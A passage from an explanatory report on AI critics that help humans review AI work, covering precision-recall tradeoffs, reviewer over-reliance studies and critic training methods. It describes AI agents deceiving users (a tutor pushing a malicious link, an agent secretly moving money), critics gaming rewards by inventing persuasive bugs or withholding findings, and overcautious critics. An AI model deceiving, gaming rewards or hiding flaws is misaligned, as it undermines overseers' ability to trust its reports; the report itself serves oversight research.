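McAleese and colleagues tried four bonuses, which produced critiques with an average of two, three, four and five quoted passages. Raters judged that larger bonuses gave more comprehensive critiques, but with more invented problems and nitpicks. A team can adjust this tradeoff by changing the bonus, without retraining the critic. The same search made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, with four to seven passages on average, but could not make them as precise as CriticGPT's.

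The researchers acknowledge that they don't know which balance is best for people who rate AI answers. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of training data at each setting and see which produced the best model, which was too expensive. The curve doesn't show which balance is best either, because it combines invented problems with nitpicks and measures how often raters preferred one critique to another, not how many false claims came with each additional bug.

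### What the extra flaws cost

To calculate the reviewing time, suppose that 1,000 AI answers contain 100 serious flaws and a reviewer needs five minutes to check each point a critic raises.

| | Strict critic | Liberal critic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points raised | 90 | 400 | 310 |
| Real flaws among them | 60 | 85 | 25 |
| Share of points that are real | 67% | 21% | 8% |
| Total checking time | 7.5 hours | 33.3 hours | 25.8 hours |
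| Checking time per real flaw | 7.5 minutes | 23.5 minutes | 62 minutes |

The liberal critic's average of 23.5 minutes per flaw understates how long the additional flaws take. The first 60 flaws take 7.5 minutes each, and the next 25 take about 62 minutes each. A designer choosing between the two critics should compare those 62 minutes with the damage that one more missed flaw would do.

The time needed to find the same flaws in another way also matters. Suppose reviewers instead spent ten minutes reading each of the 940 answers in which the strict critic had found no real flaw, and found half of the 40 remaining flaws. They would spend nearly eight hours per flaw found, so an hour per flaw is short by comparison.

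Single scores that combine precision and recall can point to the wrong critic. Zhang and colleagues rank code reviewers with one called F-beta:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

A higher β gives more weight to recall. With β = 1, the usual choice, the strict critic scores 63% and the liberal one 34%. The strict critic also leads with β = 2, by 61% to 53%, but with β = 3 the liberal critic leads by 65% to 61%. The formula includes neither the reviewer's time nor the harm from a missed flaw, so it gives no basis for choosing β. The choice also affects how real products rank. When Zhang and colleagues varied the weight, 10 of the 15 tools they ranked appeared in at least one top five. Most of these researchers work for the company that runs the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks.

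### A rule for reporting a point

A critic should report a point if the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost:

p × a × V > C + (1 − p) × b × H

Here p is the chance that the point is real, a is the chance that the reviewer accepts a real point, and V is the value of catching the flaw. C is the effort of checking the point, b is the chance that the reviewer accepts a false point, and H is the harm from accepting it.

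*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar rule for OpenAI's Codex code reviewer. The rule weighs the chance that a finding is correct, multiplied by the cost it saves, against the cost of human checking plus the expected cost of a false alarm. It has no separate terms for whether the human reviewer accepts the point. Those terms, a and b, are worth adding when deciding how specific a critique should be, because what the critique includes affects both.

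Rearranging the inequality gives the lowest chance of being real at which a point is worth reporting:

p > (C + b × H) ÷ (a × V + b × H)

The table applies this to three ways of presenting the same suspected bug. All the inputs are invented. Catching the bug saves 120 minutes of later work, and accepting a false alarm wastes 60.

| What the critique gives | Time to check | Reviewer accepts it if real | Reviewer accepts it if false | Report if the chance it is real exceeds |
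|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vague complaint about the program | 15 minutes | 50% | 10% | 32% |
| The place and a confident explanation | 5 minutes | 80% | 40% | 24% |
| The place and a test to run | 3 minutes | 90% | 5% | 5% |

The place and the test cut the checking time, and the test also keeps acceptance of false points low. The confident explanation raises acceptance of both real and false points. If the point is false, the expected harm of accepting it is 24 minutes, nearly five times as long as checking it takes. On these figures, the liberal critic's additional points, 8% of which are real, would be worth reporting only with a test.

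Looking for evidence can also show the critic that a point is false before anyone reads it. If a critic writes a test to expose a bug and the program passes, the critic has good reason to drop the point or look again. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run code.

Even a correct criticism can do harm if it leads to a bad fix. In Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), one AI agent wrote code, another reviewed it and a third acted on the review. As the third agent, Claude Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines after reading full review comments and 19 after reading short summaries. Claude Opus, a stronger model, changed 11 lines after full comments and 9 after summaries.

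In one case, when Sonnet had only the summary, it addressed all three reported problems by changing four lines. With the full comments, it restructured code in eight files, and the number of tests passed fell from 16 out of 17 to 8. Allowing Sonnet to skip fixes it was unsure of prevented the worst failures. People may not react to long comments in this way, but the result matters wherever AI agents act on critiques with little supervision.

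The rule needs a realistic value for p. A critic's stated confidence of 80% is useful only if about 80% of the points it gave that confidence have proved real, so a designer has to check old points against their outcomes. The rule also treats each point separately, but a second point about the same flaw adds little, and repeated false alarms may tire reviewers and make them less likely to accept the next real one.

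### Severity labels, rankings and limits

If reviewers don't have time for every point that passes the rule, the critic should rank the points by expected net benefit per minute of checking, not by severity or confidence alone. For example, a point with a 20% chance of preventing ten hours of lost work saves two hours in expectation. If both take equally long to check, it should rank well above a definite typo that would waste ten minutes of somebody's time.

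Severity labels let the reviewer do some of this sorting. GitHub (2026) added High, Medium and Low labels to the comments of Copilot, its AI coding assistant. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the manual for its review service, describes three labels, for bugs to fix before merging a change (adding it to the main program), nitpicks, and bugs that were there before the change. The service sorts its findings by severity and puts its longer reasoning in an expandable section, so a programmer who understands the short comment can skip it.

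A critic can seem more precise when only the comments it labels as actionable are counted. CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, tested Claude Opus 5 on about 100 known error patterns. Its *Claude Opus 5 review* (2026) reports that 39.3% of the comments marked as actionable by the model's highest tested setting hit a known issue, compared with 35.2% for the company's usual mix of models. But that setting also produced about four times as many nitpicks, and when CodeRabbit counted every comment, Opus 5 fell behind, with 28.6% against 32.8%. Opus 5 was therefore more precise only for a reviewer who skips the nitpicks.

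A limit on points is safest when it applies only to minor ones. Anthropic suggests that teams tell its reviewer to report at most five nitpicks and give a count of the rest. GitHub groups similar comments, so Copilot mentions a poor variable name once, not at every occurrence. A fixed limit on serious points would be dangerous because a large change can contain many serious bugs. AI reviewers already do badly on large changes. Zhang and colleagues found that the combined score was nearly 28 percentage points lower for changes of at least 1,000 lines than for changes of up to 50, almost entirely because recall fell.

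A critic also needs to be able to report no errors. CriticGPT's search forces at least one quotation, which suits code with a known bug but not code that may be sound. McAleese and colleagues used a version without the search when they rechecked answers that people had called flawless.

AI code review products now leave many changes without comment. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot makes no comments in 29% of its reviews and averages about 5.1 comments per review. Codex makes no comments on 64% of the pull requests that Codex itself wrote.

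Reporting nothing can inflate a critic's precision score. *The Verification Stack* (2026), which describes the review bot of OpenHands, a company that makes coding agents, counts a review with no suggestions as perfectly precise. A critic that never commented would therefore score 100% on precision. OpenHands also measures recall, on which such a critic would score poorly.

People can also misread a review that reports no errors. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk" because teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. A message such as "no serious problem found in the login code; other files not checked" would be less misleading than "no issues", provided the critic kept an accurate record of what it had examined.

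### Why builders of code reviewers favour precision

OpenAI and GitHub have explained why they prefer fewer, more reliable comments. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues argue that people bypass a slow or noisy safety tool, which then catches nothing. They therefore accepted "modestly reduced recall" in return for developers' trust. In their view, even a correct comment can have negative value, such as one about a typo in private research notes. GitHub began in 2024 by aiming for thoroughness. It now holds that "silence is better than noise", having concluded that developers wanted comments that helped them finish a change quickly.

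The companies' figures show that developers act on many of the comments. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of them. This rate measures how useful the reported points were, but not whether the threshold is right, because nobody knows how many real flaws the reviewer found and withheld. Trębacz and colleagues report seeing fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes, but give no numbers. They call their balance "an opinionated guess", so the question McAleese and colleagues left open in 2024 was still open at the end of 2025.

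The argument about adoption applies less to hired overseers, because an organisation can require them to check every point and pay them for the time, whereas a programmer can switch off an irritating tool. The organisation still has to consider the cost of checking and the harm done when overseers accept false alarms.

OpenAI lets users give written instructions on how much to report, from only the most certain and critical problems to as many findings as possible. Such instructions can have a larger effect than the user intended. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* warns that a model told to "be conservative" may investigate the code as thoroughly as before and find the bugs but not report them, which raises precision and lowers recall. Anthropic gives a similar warning about the newer Opus 5.

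Anthropic recommends giving the model a concrete threshold, such as reporting anything that could cause incorrect behaviour, a failed test or a misleading result, and omitting preferences about style and naming. This threshold specifies which flaws matter but not how sure the model must be to report one, so a designer should specify both.

### When a missed flaw is very costly

The reporting rule favours recall when missing a flaw would do great damage. Suppose a missed security hole would create 10,000 minutes of work, about four working weeks, instead of 120. If the other figures for the confident explanation stay the same, the threshold falls from 24% to below 0.4%. Nearly any credible suspicion is then worth checking, as long as the reviewers have time.

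Some builders make this case for their own products. Augment Code, which sells an AI code reviewer, argues that strict thresholds reduce visible noise but hide real defects. CodeRabbit advises teams that are most concerned about missed issues to pair Opus 5 with a reviewer that catches more. In CodeRabbit's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 69.7% of the known issues and Opus 5 caught 55.2% at its highest tested setting, but only 31.6% of Sol's comments were worth keeping. CodeRabbit tested the models at different times and under different conditions, so the gap is only approximate.

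Shah (2026), writing for Augment, argues in *How Accurate Is AI Code Review?* that precision matters most when the reviewer can block a change, while recall matters more when it only gives advice. The power to block raises the harm of a false alarm, because sound work has to wait until somebody overrules the critic. For access to dangerous systems, that delay may still do much less harm than a missed flaw.

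Automated checks used in training should also favor recall. Trębacz and colleagues accept over-sensitive checks in training because the aim is to catch as many mistakes as possible and no person has to read each false alarm. They advise against using the same checker for training and human review. A model trained too hard to satisfy an over-sensitive checker may become overly cautious and frustrate users.

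A critic can also search broadly and leave the decision about what to report until later. Anthropic suggests telling the model to report every issue with its confidence and estimated severity, then filtering in a separate step. OpenCodeReview uses a cautious filter that sees only the changed code and deletes a comment only if that code contradicts it. The filter keeps comments that depend on other files, and if its output is unreadable, the system keeps every comment. Li and colleagues credit this filter with much of their system's precision, but their comparison with Claude Code was between whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the filter's effect.

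Filtering can remove real flaws without anyone noticing. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, notes that deleting doubtful points can raise precision without the report showing how many of the deleted points were real. Kwon adds that OpenCodeReview keeps no list or count of what its filter removes, even though the filter's instructions say that losing a correct comment is the worse error. In security work, where *ZeroFalse* (2025) tested language models as filters for code scanner warnings, a deleted point could be a real vulnerability.

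A designer can measure the loss by saving the deleted points and having people check a random sample. In the invented example, suppose the strict critic is the liberal one with a filter that removes 310 points. A sample of 62 would contain about five real flaws and take just over five hours to check. If any of the five were serious enough, the team could loosen the filter only for that kind of flaw.

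## Getting reviewers to check a critique before accepting it

Even a critic that filters its points carefully will sometimes report a false flaw or miss a real one. Reviewers can catch false points by checking the critique, and can catch missed flaws by continuing to look for them. But reviewers often defer to the AI instead. They may accept a false point because its detail makes it convincing, much as people followed wrong verdicts in the DeepMind study and rejected safe translations in the study by Ki and colleagues. They may also approve work because the critic found nothing wrong with it.

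### How much "no errors found" tells a reviewer

False reassurance means approving faulty work because a critic reported no errors. Suppose 20 of 100 programs are faulty. The critic identifies the flaw in 12 of them and reports nothing for the other 8. It also raises false alarms about 8 of the 80 sound programs. The remaining 80 programs get the message "no errors found", but 8 of them are faulty. A program with that message therefore has a 10% chance of being faulty, compared with 20% before the critique.

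Now suppose reviewers confirm every real flaw the critic reports and find half of the other flaws when they search on their own.

| How reviewers work | Faulty programs they approve |
|---|---|
| No critic, search every program | 10 |
| Critic, no search after "no errors found" | 8 |
| Critic, full search after "no errors found" | 4 |

Reviewers who trust the message lose two-thirds of the critic's benefit. The last figure may be optimistic, because the flaws a critic misses may also be harder for people to find.

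A critique that lists three real flaws can falsely reassure reviewers about the rest of the work. This may have happened to the developers who mostly stayed on the lines GPT-4 had commented on. A designer can measure this effect by giving reviewers faulty work that the critic has wrongly passed and showing only half the reviewers the message "no errors found". If that half catches fewer flaws, the difference is how many the message caused them to miss.

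### Showing the opposing case

People who have heard only one side of an argument may not think of the other, so a critic could present both. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 people and an older OpenAI model. The questions had two possible answers and covered medicine, law and Lojban, an invented language, so most participants knew little about them. Each participant got four questions. The model had answered three of them correctly when the researchers asked it directly, but participants knew only that it was usually right.

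Participants first answered each question and said how confident they were. Half then read the model's arguments for both answers. All participants then questioned the model freely and answered again. The whole process took about seven minutes per question.

Participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% at the end. The model's answers were right 75% of the time, so somebody who always copied them would have done slightly better than the average participant. Deferring to a good model is a sensible strategy for a person with no knowledge of the subject. Being more sceptical helps only if the person has some way to tell wrong answers from right ones.

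The two arguments seem to have provided a little of that. People who read them were more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. The odds they gave to the model's answer also rose less, roughly tripling on average, compared with a fivefold rise for the other participants. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Their confidence ratings were less accurate, probably because they doubted a model that was usually right.

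Some participants exposed wrong answers by getting the model to contradict itself. This would work less well with a current model that makes fewer slips, and Recchia and colleagues warn that it would probably fail against a competent deceiver.

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit. Their 450 participants read a mock social media feed containing two posts that were illegal under German law, then chose the legal category each one fell under. A third had no AI help, a third saw one recommended category with a short explanation, and the rest saw arguments for and against several categories, with none selected in advance. The AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

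| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation with an explanation | 86.7% | 46% |
| Arguments for and against | 82% | 74% |

When the AI was wrong, its arguments favoured the wrong category, so the gain of 28 percentage points did not come from giving people a balanced case. The benefit was greatest when the wrong category was close to the right one, such as when the AI labelled hate speech as incitement. People needed less help to reject a category unrelated to the post.

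The version with arguments on both sides also removed the recommendation, so some of the 28 points may come from hiding the verdict, which would take less work than writing opposing arguments. That explanation would fit the DeepMind study, where supported verdicts did the most harm and opposing outputs made no reliable difference.

When the AI was right, the median decision took 236 seconds with arguments for and against, compared with 204 seconds with a recommendation. Accuracy also fell from 86.7% to 82%, which could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real loss. If both rows of the table held exactly, arguments on both sides would give better results unless the AI was right more than about 86% of the time. Many code critics have much lower precision than that, so for them the opposing case may be worth the extra time and the possible loss of accuracy when the critic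 is right.

People who read both sides made better choices but did not write better explanations of them, so an overseer who has to write up a flaw for someone else may need separate help with the writing. People who read both sides were also no less likely to recommend severe action against the post when the AI's category was too broad.

Offering an alternative answer is less useful if people see no argument against either option. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the two likeliest answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 122 questions where the model was unsure. Each answer came with a brief explanation in its favour. When the model's main answer was right, people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. When it was wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which was not a significant gain, and people still adopted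 an AI suggestion 61% of the time. They also tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, including in some cases where the second was correct. A designer who presents two sides should probably vary which comes first.

For a critique, the opposing case would be the best reason to reject each point. Suppose a critic reports that all the lists made by `[[]] * n` are the same list. The opposing case might be that sharing is harmless if the rest of the program only reads them. If the critic makes the same complaint about `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, the opposing case would be that the complaint is false because Python creates a new list each time. The second argument saves the reviewer from a false alarm, but the first could give a hurried reviewer an excuse to ignore a real bug.

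### Requiring a check of the evidence

A system could require reviewers to check the passage or test that supports a point before they can accept it. People often skip this check when it is optional. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, four people rated a conference paper using an AI critique. Only two of them opened the paper, and all four found the task easier than ordinary reviewing.

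But making people do research is not enough. In the second study in *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on the same subjects as before. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. The answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could look up to test its answer.

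The list did not help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people who didn't. In the first of the study's two waves, the list made people slightly less accurate. Each participant did about 16 hours of research, at 20 minutes per question, and ended up no more accurate than the AI. A separate group of ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%, and two of them were more accurate than all 106 participants in the main study.

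People became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This happened even in the second wave, when they earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have grown more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. For example, if an answer contains five true statements and one false one, someone who looks up only the true ones will become more confident in the whole answer.

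The suggested questions shared this weakness. Domain experts judged that only about 40% of them were likely to lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction. One list, for a translation into Lojban, included a question about the exact meaning of the two words that differed between the options. But it also included questions about phrases that appeared in both options, and the answers to those could not show which option was right.

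A required check should therefore give a different result if the critique's point is false. For the shared-list bug, the reviewer could be asked to append to the first list and print the others, since just reading about Python lists wouldn't test the point. For a claim about a source, the system could display the passage and ask the reviewer to enter the figure it contains. Recchia's participants did open-ended research, so their results are only indirect evidence about such narrow checks. The DeepMind results with selected quotations are more encouraging, at least for people without much practice.

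Each check takes time, and reviewers may learn to click through the checks without doing them if most points turn out to be correct. Checks also don't help when the critic reports nothing, because there is no cited passage to check. For those cases, the system could occasionally have the reviewer examine a passage that the critic judged sound.

### Splitting the task

A reviewer can also answer several smaller questions instead of making one large judgment. Xu and colleagues tried this on the same 122 questions. GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine parts on average and proposed an answer to each part. People answered the parts where its confidence was below 80%, about one in five, and GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one.

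This produced no reliable gain, so it also avoided the lopsided gains that came from showing the top two answers. Accuracy was 35.8% where the AI had been right, compared with 43.5% for unaided people, and 20.5% where it had been wrong, compared with 19.3%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The paper attributes the lack of over-reliance to people not seeing the AI's answers, but this explanation is doubtful because the paper also describes a screen that displayed them.

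The effect seemed to depend on the type of question, although the groups were small. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 45% unaided to 55% on questions that required several separate facts, and from 37.5% to 62.5% on questions about long stories. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%. Many of those questions required considering several constraints together, and the AI was sometimes confident about every part but wrong overall.

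The worst results came from the cases most relevant to AI oversight, 17 in which people had to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. Unaided people got 9 of these right by majority vote, but when the task was split into parts, all 17 final answers were wrong.

The parts had left out the main question, which was whether the assistant was deceiving its user. In one conversation about gardening, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link, and GPT-5-mini divided the case into ten questions about gardening. In another, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 questions about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered them all confidently, and did not ask people anything. This is another form of false reassurance, since every small check can pass without anyone asking about deception.

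A system that splits a review should therefore keep the overall question as one of the parts and give it to a person who has seen the whole case. Xu and colleagues also propose limiting a review to five or six parts, because people may lose track of how the parts fit together. The AI's confidence is a poor guide to which parts need a person, since on the deception tasks it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

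### Judging first and seeing the critique second

Reviewers who have already examined the work can compare a critique with what they found. In *EduPanel*, by Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), 12 experts with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects of quality. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones. The analysis covers 26 of these wrong scores, nine too generous and 17 too harsh, each at least two points away from the AI's original score. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors.

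Experts clearly disagreed with 51% of the AI's overly generous scores, which resemble a wrong "no errors found", and 40% of its overly harsh ones, which resemble a false point in a critique. They also disagreed with 10% of its correct scores. Even though these experts had already judged the work, they did not clearly object to about half of the AI's mistakes.

The planted errors nevertheless had little effect on the experts' own scores. They revised 21% of their scores after seeing a planted error, but only about a sixth of those revisions (roughly 11 of 312 scores) moved towards it. When the AI was correct, they revised 17%. The rates are similar, so the experts seem to have mostly kept their first judgment whether the AI was right or wrong.

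This preserves bad first judgments as well as good ones. One biology video placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI flagged the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation in their first round. Xu and colleagues saw a similar problem with questions about long texts, where people who seemed to have formed a strong opinion overrode correct AI suggestions. But a low number of revisions does not always mean that reviewers relied too little on the AI, since many first scores needed no change.

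The experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw AI scores that the researchers had not altered. No group scored the videos twice without AI help, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The researcher who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments. Measured against the experts' own first-round consensus, the improvement was smaller, between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

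Recchia's participants also answered before they consulted the model, but they still moved strongly towards its view. The teachers may have been less swayed because they had good reasons for their first scores, while people guessing about surgery or Lojban had little reason to stand by their answers. Neither study compared judging before seeing the AI's output with judging after, so this is only a plausible reading.

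Participants in the small peer-review study worked in the reverse order, reading the AI critique first, which may have anchored their nearly identical ratings. One of the two who opened the paper thought the procedure had lowered the quality of the result and worried that the critique might be biased. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* suggests that a long critique may steer people by its choice of issues, while a short one may omit evidence they need.

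Reviewers who judge the work before seeing the critique must do a complete unaided review, so an organisation that wanted the critic to save time would lose most of the time saved. It could instead reserve the procedure for high-stakes work and a random sample of the rest. If several people review the same work, at least one of them could do so without seeing the critique.

### Choosing a remedy

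The remedies differ most in how they deal with false reassurance.

| Remedy | When the critic makes a false point | When the critic misses a flaw | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge first | The reviewer has an independent view to compare with it | The reviewer has already searched | A full review; good criticism may change too few minds |
| Show the opposing case | The reviewer sees a reason to reject it | Little help, unless the critic must also argue that the work is faulty | More reading; excuses to dismiss real flaws |
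| Require a decisive check | The check can show that it is false | No help, unless the checks include passages the critic passed | Time for every point |
| Split the task | Helps only if one part tests the point | Can hide the flaw if no part asks the main question | Several answers for each decision |

If a test can settle a point, the reviewer should run it, since an opposing argument would only add reading. An opposing argument is more useful for points that no test can settle, such as whether a summary leaves out something important. The most direct remedy for a false "no errors found" is to have reviewers judge the work first, so that they look for flaws before learning that the critic found none.

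## Training a critic to be specific and correct

A critic that invents and misses fewer flaws leaves fewer mistakes for its reviewers to catch. How often it makes these mistakes depends partly on what developers reward during training. Ideally they would reward critiques that help a person judge the work correctly, but measuring that for thousands of critiques is slow and expensive. They use substitutes, such as how closely a critique resembles human ones, whether raters prefer it, how well another model fixes the work with it, or whether its claims pass a check. A critic can score well on any of these without becoming more useful to a reviewer.

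### Imitating human critiques

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic by imitation, in rounds. The model first learned to summarise from summaries that people wrote. People then criticised the model's summaries and rewrote the faulty ones, and the model learned to predict those critiques and rewrites. Once it could produce critiques, people marked which were valid and helpful.

Those last labels gave the model a separate helpfulness score. It worked like the model's flaw score, except that the question was whether a particular critique was valid and helpful:

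helpfulness score = P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. The critic needed a filter like this because the researchers made it write a critique even when the answer was perfect. When large models generated several critiques and used the highest-scoring one to revise their own summaries, the summaries improved more than when the models revised without a critique.

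Imitation teaches a critic what human critiques look like, but not necessarily how to find the flaws they describe. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with a critic for computer programs. The researchers showed a coding model each program's test results, had it write critiques, and then trained it to produce the same critiques without seeing the results.

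The trained critic became better at telling working programs from broken ones, but its critiques did not lead to more correct programs. After one round of revision, 8.4% of programs were correct, the same as with the untrained model's critiques. The revisions also broke more programs that had been correct (3.0% of all programs, up from 1.8%). The critic was trained on critiques written with knowledge of a failed test, so it may have learned to describe failures confidently without having seen any. *RefCritic* (2025), which trained critics for mathematics, likewise found that training by imitation improved critiques but did not make them comprehensive.

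### Planting bugs and ranking the critiques

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT mainly on programs with bugs that people had planted:

1. A contractor edits a model-written program to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the program three times. If it finds the bug every time, they try a trickier one.
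3. The contractor ranks four critiques of the faulty program. Three come from models, and the fourth is the contractor's own description of the bug.
4. A reward model learns to predict the rankings.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

McAleese and colleagues' dataset had about 7,300 programs with planted bugs, judging by the sizes they report. The training had a large effect. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to miss as few planted bugs as CriticGPT did.

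Planted bugs make critiques easier to judge. When raters read a critique of an ordinary program, they have to work out whether the critique's claims are true, which can be hard if the claims are obscure, and whether it missed anything serious. With a planted bug, they can check whether the critique mentions that bug. Raters agreed much more often on this than on whether a critique was comprehensive, contained nitpicks or invented a problem. A description of a known bug also helped them agree more often about which of two critiques was better. They often disagreed about this when the critiques were of ordinary ChatGPT code that had received low ratings.

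The reward model learns from the raters' rankings, so if two raters put the same critiques in opposite orders, it learns little about which is better. Critics trained only on unmodified programs did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that inconsistent rankings were the cause. However, they used GPT-4 rather than people to score this comparison. Many unmodified programs contain no serious bug, so those critics may have done worse because they had fewer serious bugs to learn from.

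A critic trained this way can specialise too much in the kinds of bugs people plant. Without its search method, CriticGPT learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, and on natural errors it could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT. Planting may also favour bugs that are easy to locate. A contractor who edits one fragment of a program creates a bug with an obvious location, which gives the critic no practice with faults that arise from how several files interact. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to plant the bugs, which might produce errors more like those models make naturally.

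Rewarding a critic for mentioning a known bug could also encourage long lists, since each extra point is another chance to name the bug. To prevent this, McAleese and colleagues trained the reward model on raters' overall rankings and told raters to prefer critiques that were accurate and concise as well as comprehensive. These rankings were still biased, because raters tended to overrate critiques they had written themselves.

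The reward model was also useful after training for rechecking answers that people had called flawless. When the researchers started with the critiques it scored highest, they were more likely to find a real problem, and a smaller share of the problems raised were invented.

### Rewarding critiques that lead to a fix

Ranking critiques by hand takes a lot of work. Another method, which doesn't require anyone to read the critiques, is to give each critique to a second model, have that model revise the work, and reward the critic if the revision is good.

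Xie and colleagues used this method for the second stage of their critic's training. The critic wrote several critiques of each program, a fixed coding model revised the program in response to each one, and a critique earned a reward only if the revised program passed every test. On a set of difficult competition problems, one round of revision raised the share of correct programs from 7.9% to 11.8%, and three rounds raised it to 15.2%. Only 0.9% of all programs were correct before the revisions and incorrect after them.

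The critic also raised the score of GPT-4o, a stronger model it had not trained with, from 20.6% to 23.0% on the same problems. On two other programming tests, GPT-4o gained about one percentage point or less.

As a side effect of the reward, 16.6% of the coding model's revised programs ran out of time on one of those other tests, compared with 10.5% of its original ones. The critic also tended to prompt larger rewrites than the untrained model did. Advice to restructure a program is little help to a reviewer who needs to know which line is wrong, though larger rewrites are no disadvantage when only the test results count.

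Many tasks have no tests for checking an answer. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) had another model write five revisions of the answer for each critique, and a judge model compare each revision with the original. Each critique's reward was the share of its revisions judged better than the original, with ties counting as half.

With one small Llama critic, GPT-4 preferred the revised answers 84% of the time after this training, up from 76% before. The researchers also trained the same critic to write critiques that a judge model preferred in direct comparisons. That version scored only 73%, so critiques that look better to a judge don't necessarily lead to better revisions.

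However, these percentages overstate how much the critiques helped, because much of the score reflects the benefit of writing a second draft. When models revised their own answers without a separate critic, GPT-4 still preferred the revisions 73% of the time.

Rewarding a critic for successful revisions can also leave it poor at telling whether there is a flaw at all. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed this with mathematics problems in *Critique-RL*. If the original answer is right, a critic can earn the reward by saying nothing that would make the other model change it. Critics rewarded for a correct final answer became too cautious, protecting right answers but doing little to fix wrong ones. Critics given 1 point for fixing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a right one became too aggressive, fixing more wrong answers but spoiling more right ones. A human reviewer would get false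 reassurance from the cautious critics and false alarms from the aggressive ones.

Xi and colleagues solved much of this by training in two stages. They first rewarded the critic only for correctly judging whether the original answer was right. In the second stage, they kept this reward and added one for successful revisions. On a set of competition mathematics problems, their larger critic judged 85% of answers correctly, compared with 71% for a critic trained by Xie and colleagues' method. Final accuracy was 58%, compared with 54% for the other critic and 46% with no critic. Without the second stage's safeguards for correct verdicts, a smaller critic's accuracy at judging answers fell from 83% to 78%. *RefCritic* also rewards both correct verdicts and useful revisions.

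### Advice that helps a model but not a person

A model can often improve its work after a hint that would be of little use to a human reviewer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model criticise a larger one. The small model could suggest that a condition was missing or that the larger model should check a boundary case, without having to find the error itself. The larger model could then use its own knowledge to correct its answer. A person who reads "check the boundary cases" still doesn't know whether the answer is wrong.

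On a test of following instructions, the chance to revise seems to have mattered more than the quality of the critique. The larger model got at least one of 16 attempts right on 78% of tasks without critiques and 91% with them. When the researchers reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any, the figure was still 88%.

On difficult science questions, the critiques' content mattered more. The model answered 84% of questions correctly in at least one of 16 attempts without critiques, 90% with a new critique for each answer, and 83% with the harmful critiques. The best result, 92%, came from taking one critique that had fixed a wrong answer and reusing it for every answer to the same question. The researchers had to know the correct answers to choose that critique, so the method would not work in ordinary use. But the result shows a critique can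 help a model even if it was written about a different answer. A human reviewer given such a critique, however, might search for an error that isn't in the work.

Jin and colleagues selected critiques for training only if they were followed by a successful revision and also passed a separate check for relevance and usefulness. They added the check because a vague or irrelevant critique can precede a successful revision without causing the improvement.

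A critic could also earn the reward by solving the problem itself and giving the answer. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) guards against a similar shortcut in a model that rewrites questions so that another model can answer them. The rewriting model loses reward if its version makes the correct answer much easier to predict, which suggests that the rewritten question contains the answer. A critic's correction may be useful, but a reviewer who couldn't check the original answer may not be able to check the replacement either.

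### Rewarding a critic for being convincing

Developers could try to make critiques convincing to people by rewarding the critic when it convinces a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested a version of this with an AI judge. One critic earned reward for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and another for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The second critic's reward rose only slowly during training.

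This reward doesn't require the critic's argument to be correct, even when its verdict is. If a program is broken, a critic can succeed by inventing a bug that the judge finds plausible, without mentioning the real one. The researchers did not analyse these critiques in detail, so it is unclear whether their critic did this.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes research in which training on human feedback made models more persuasive, so people accepted wrong answers more often. A critic could become more persuasive in the same way if it is trained on the preferences of raters who can't check its claims.

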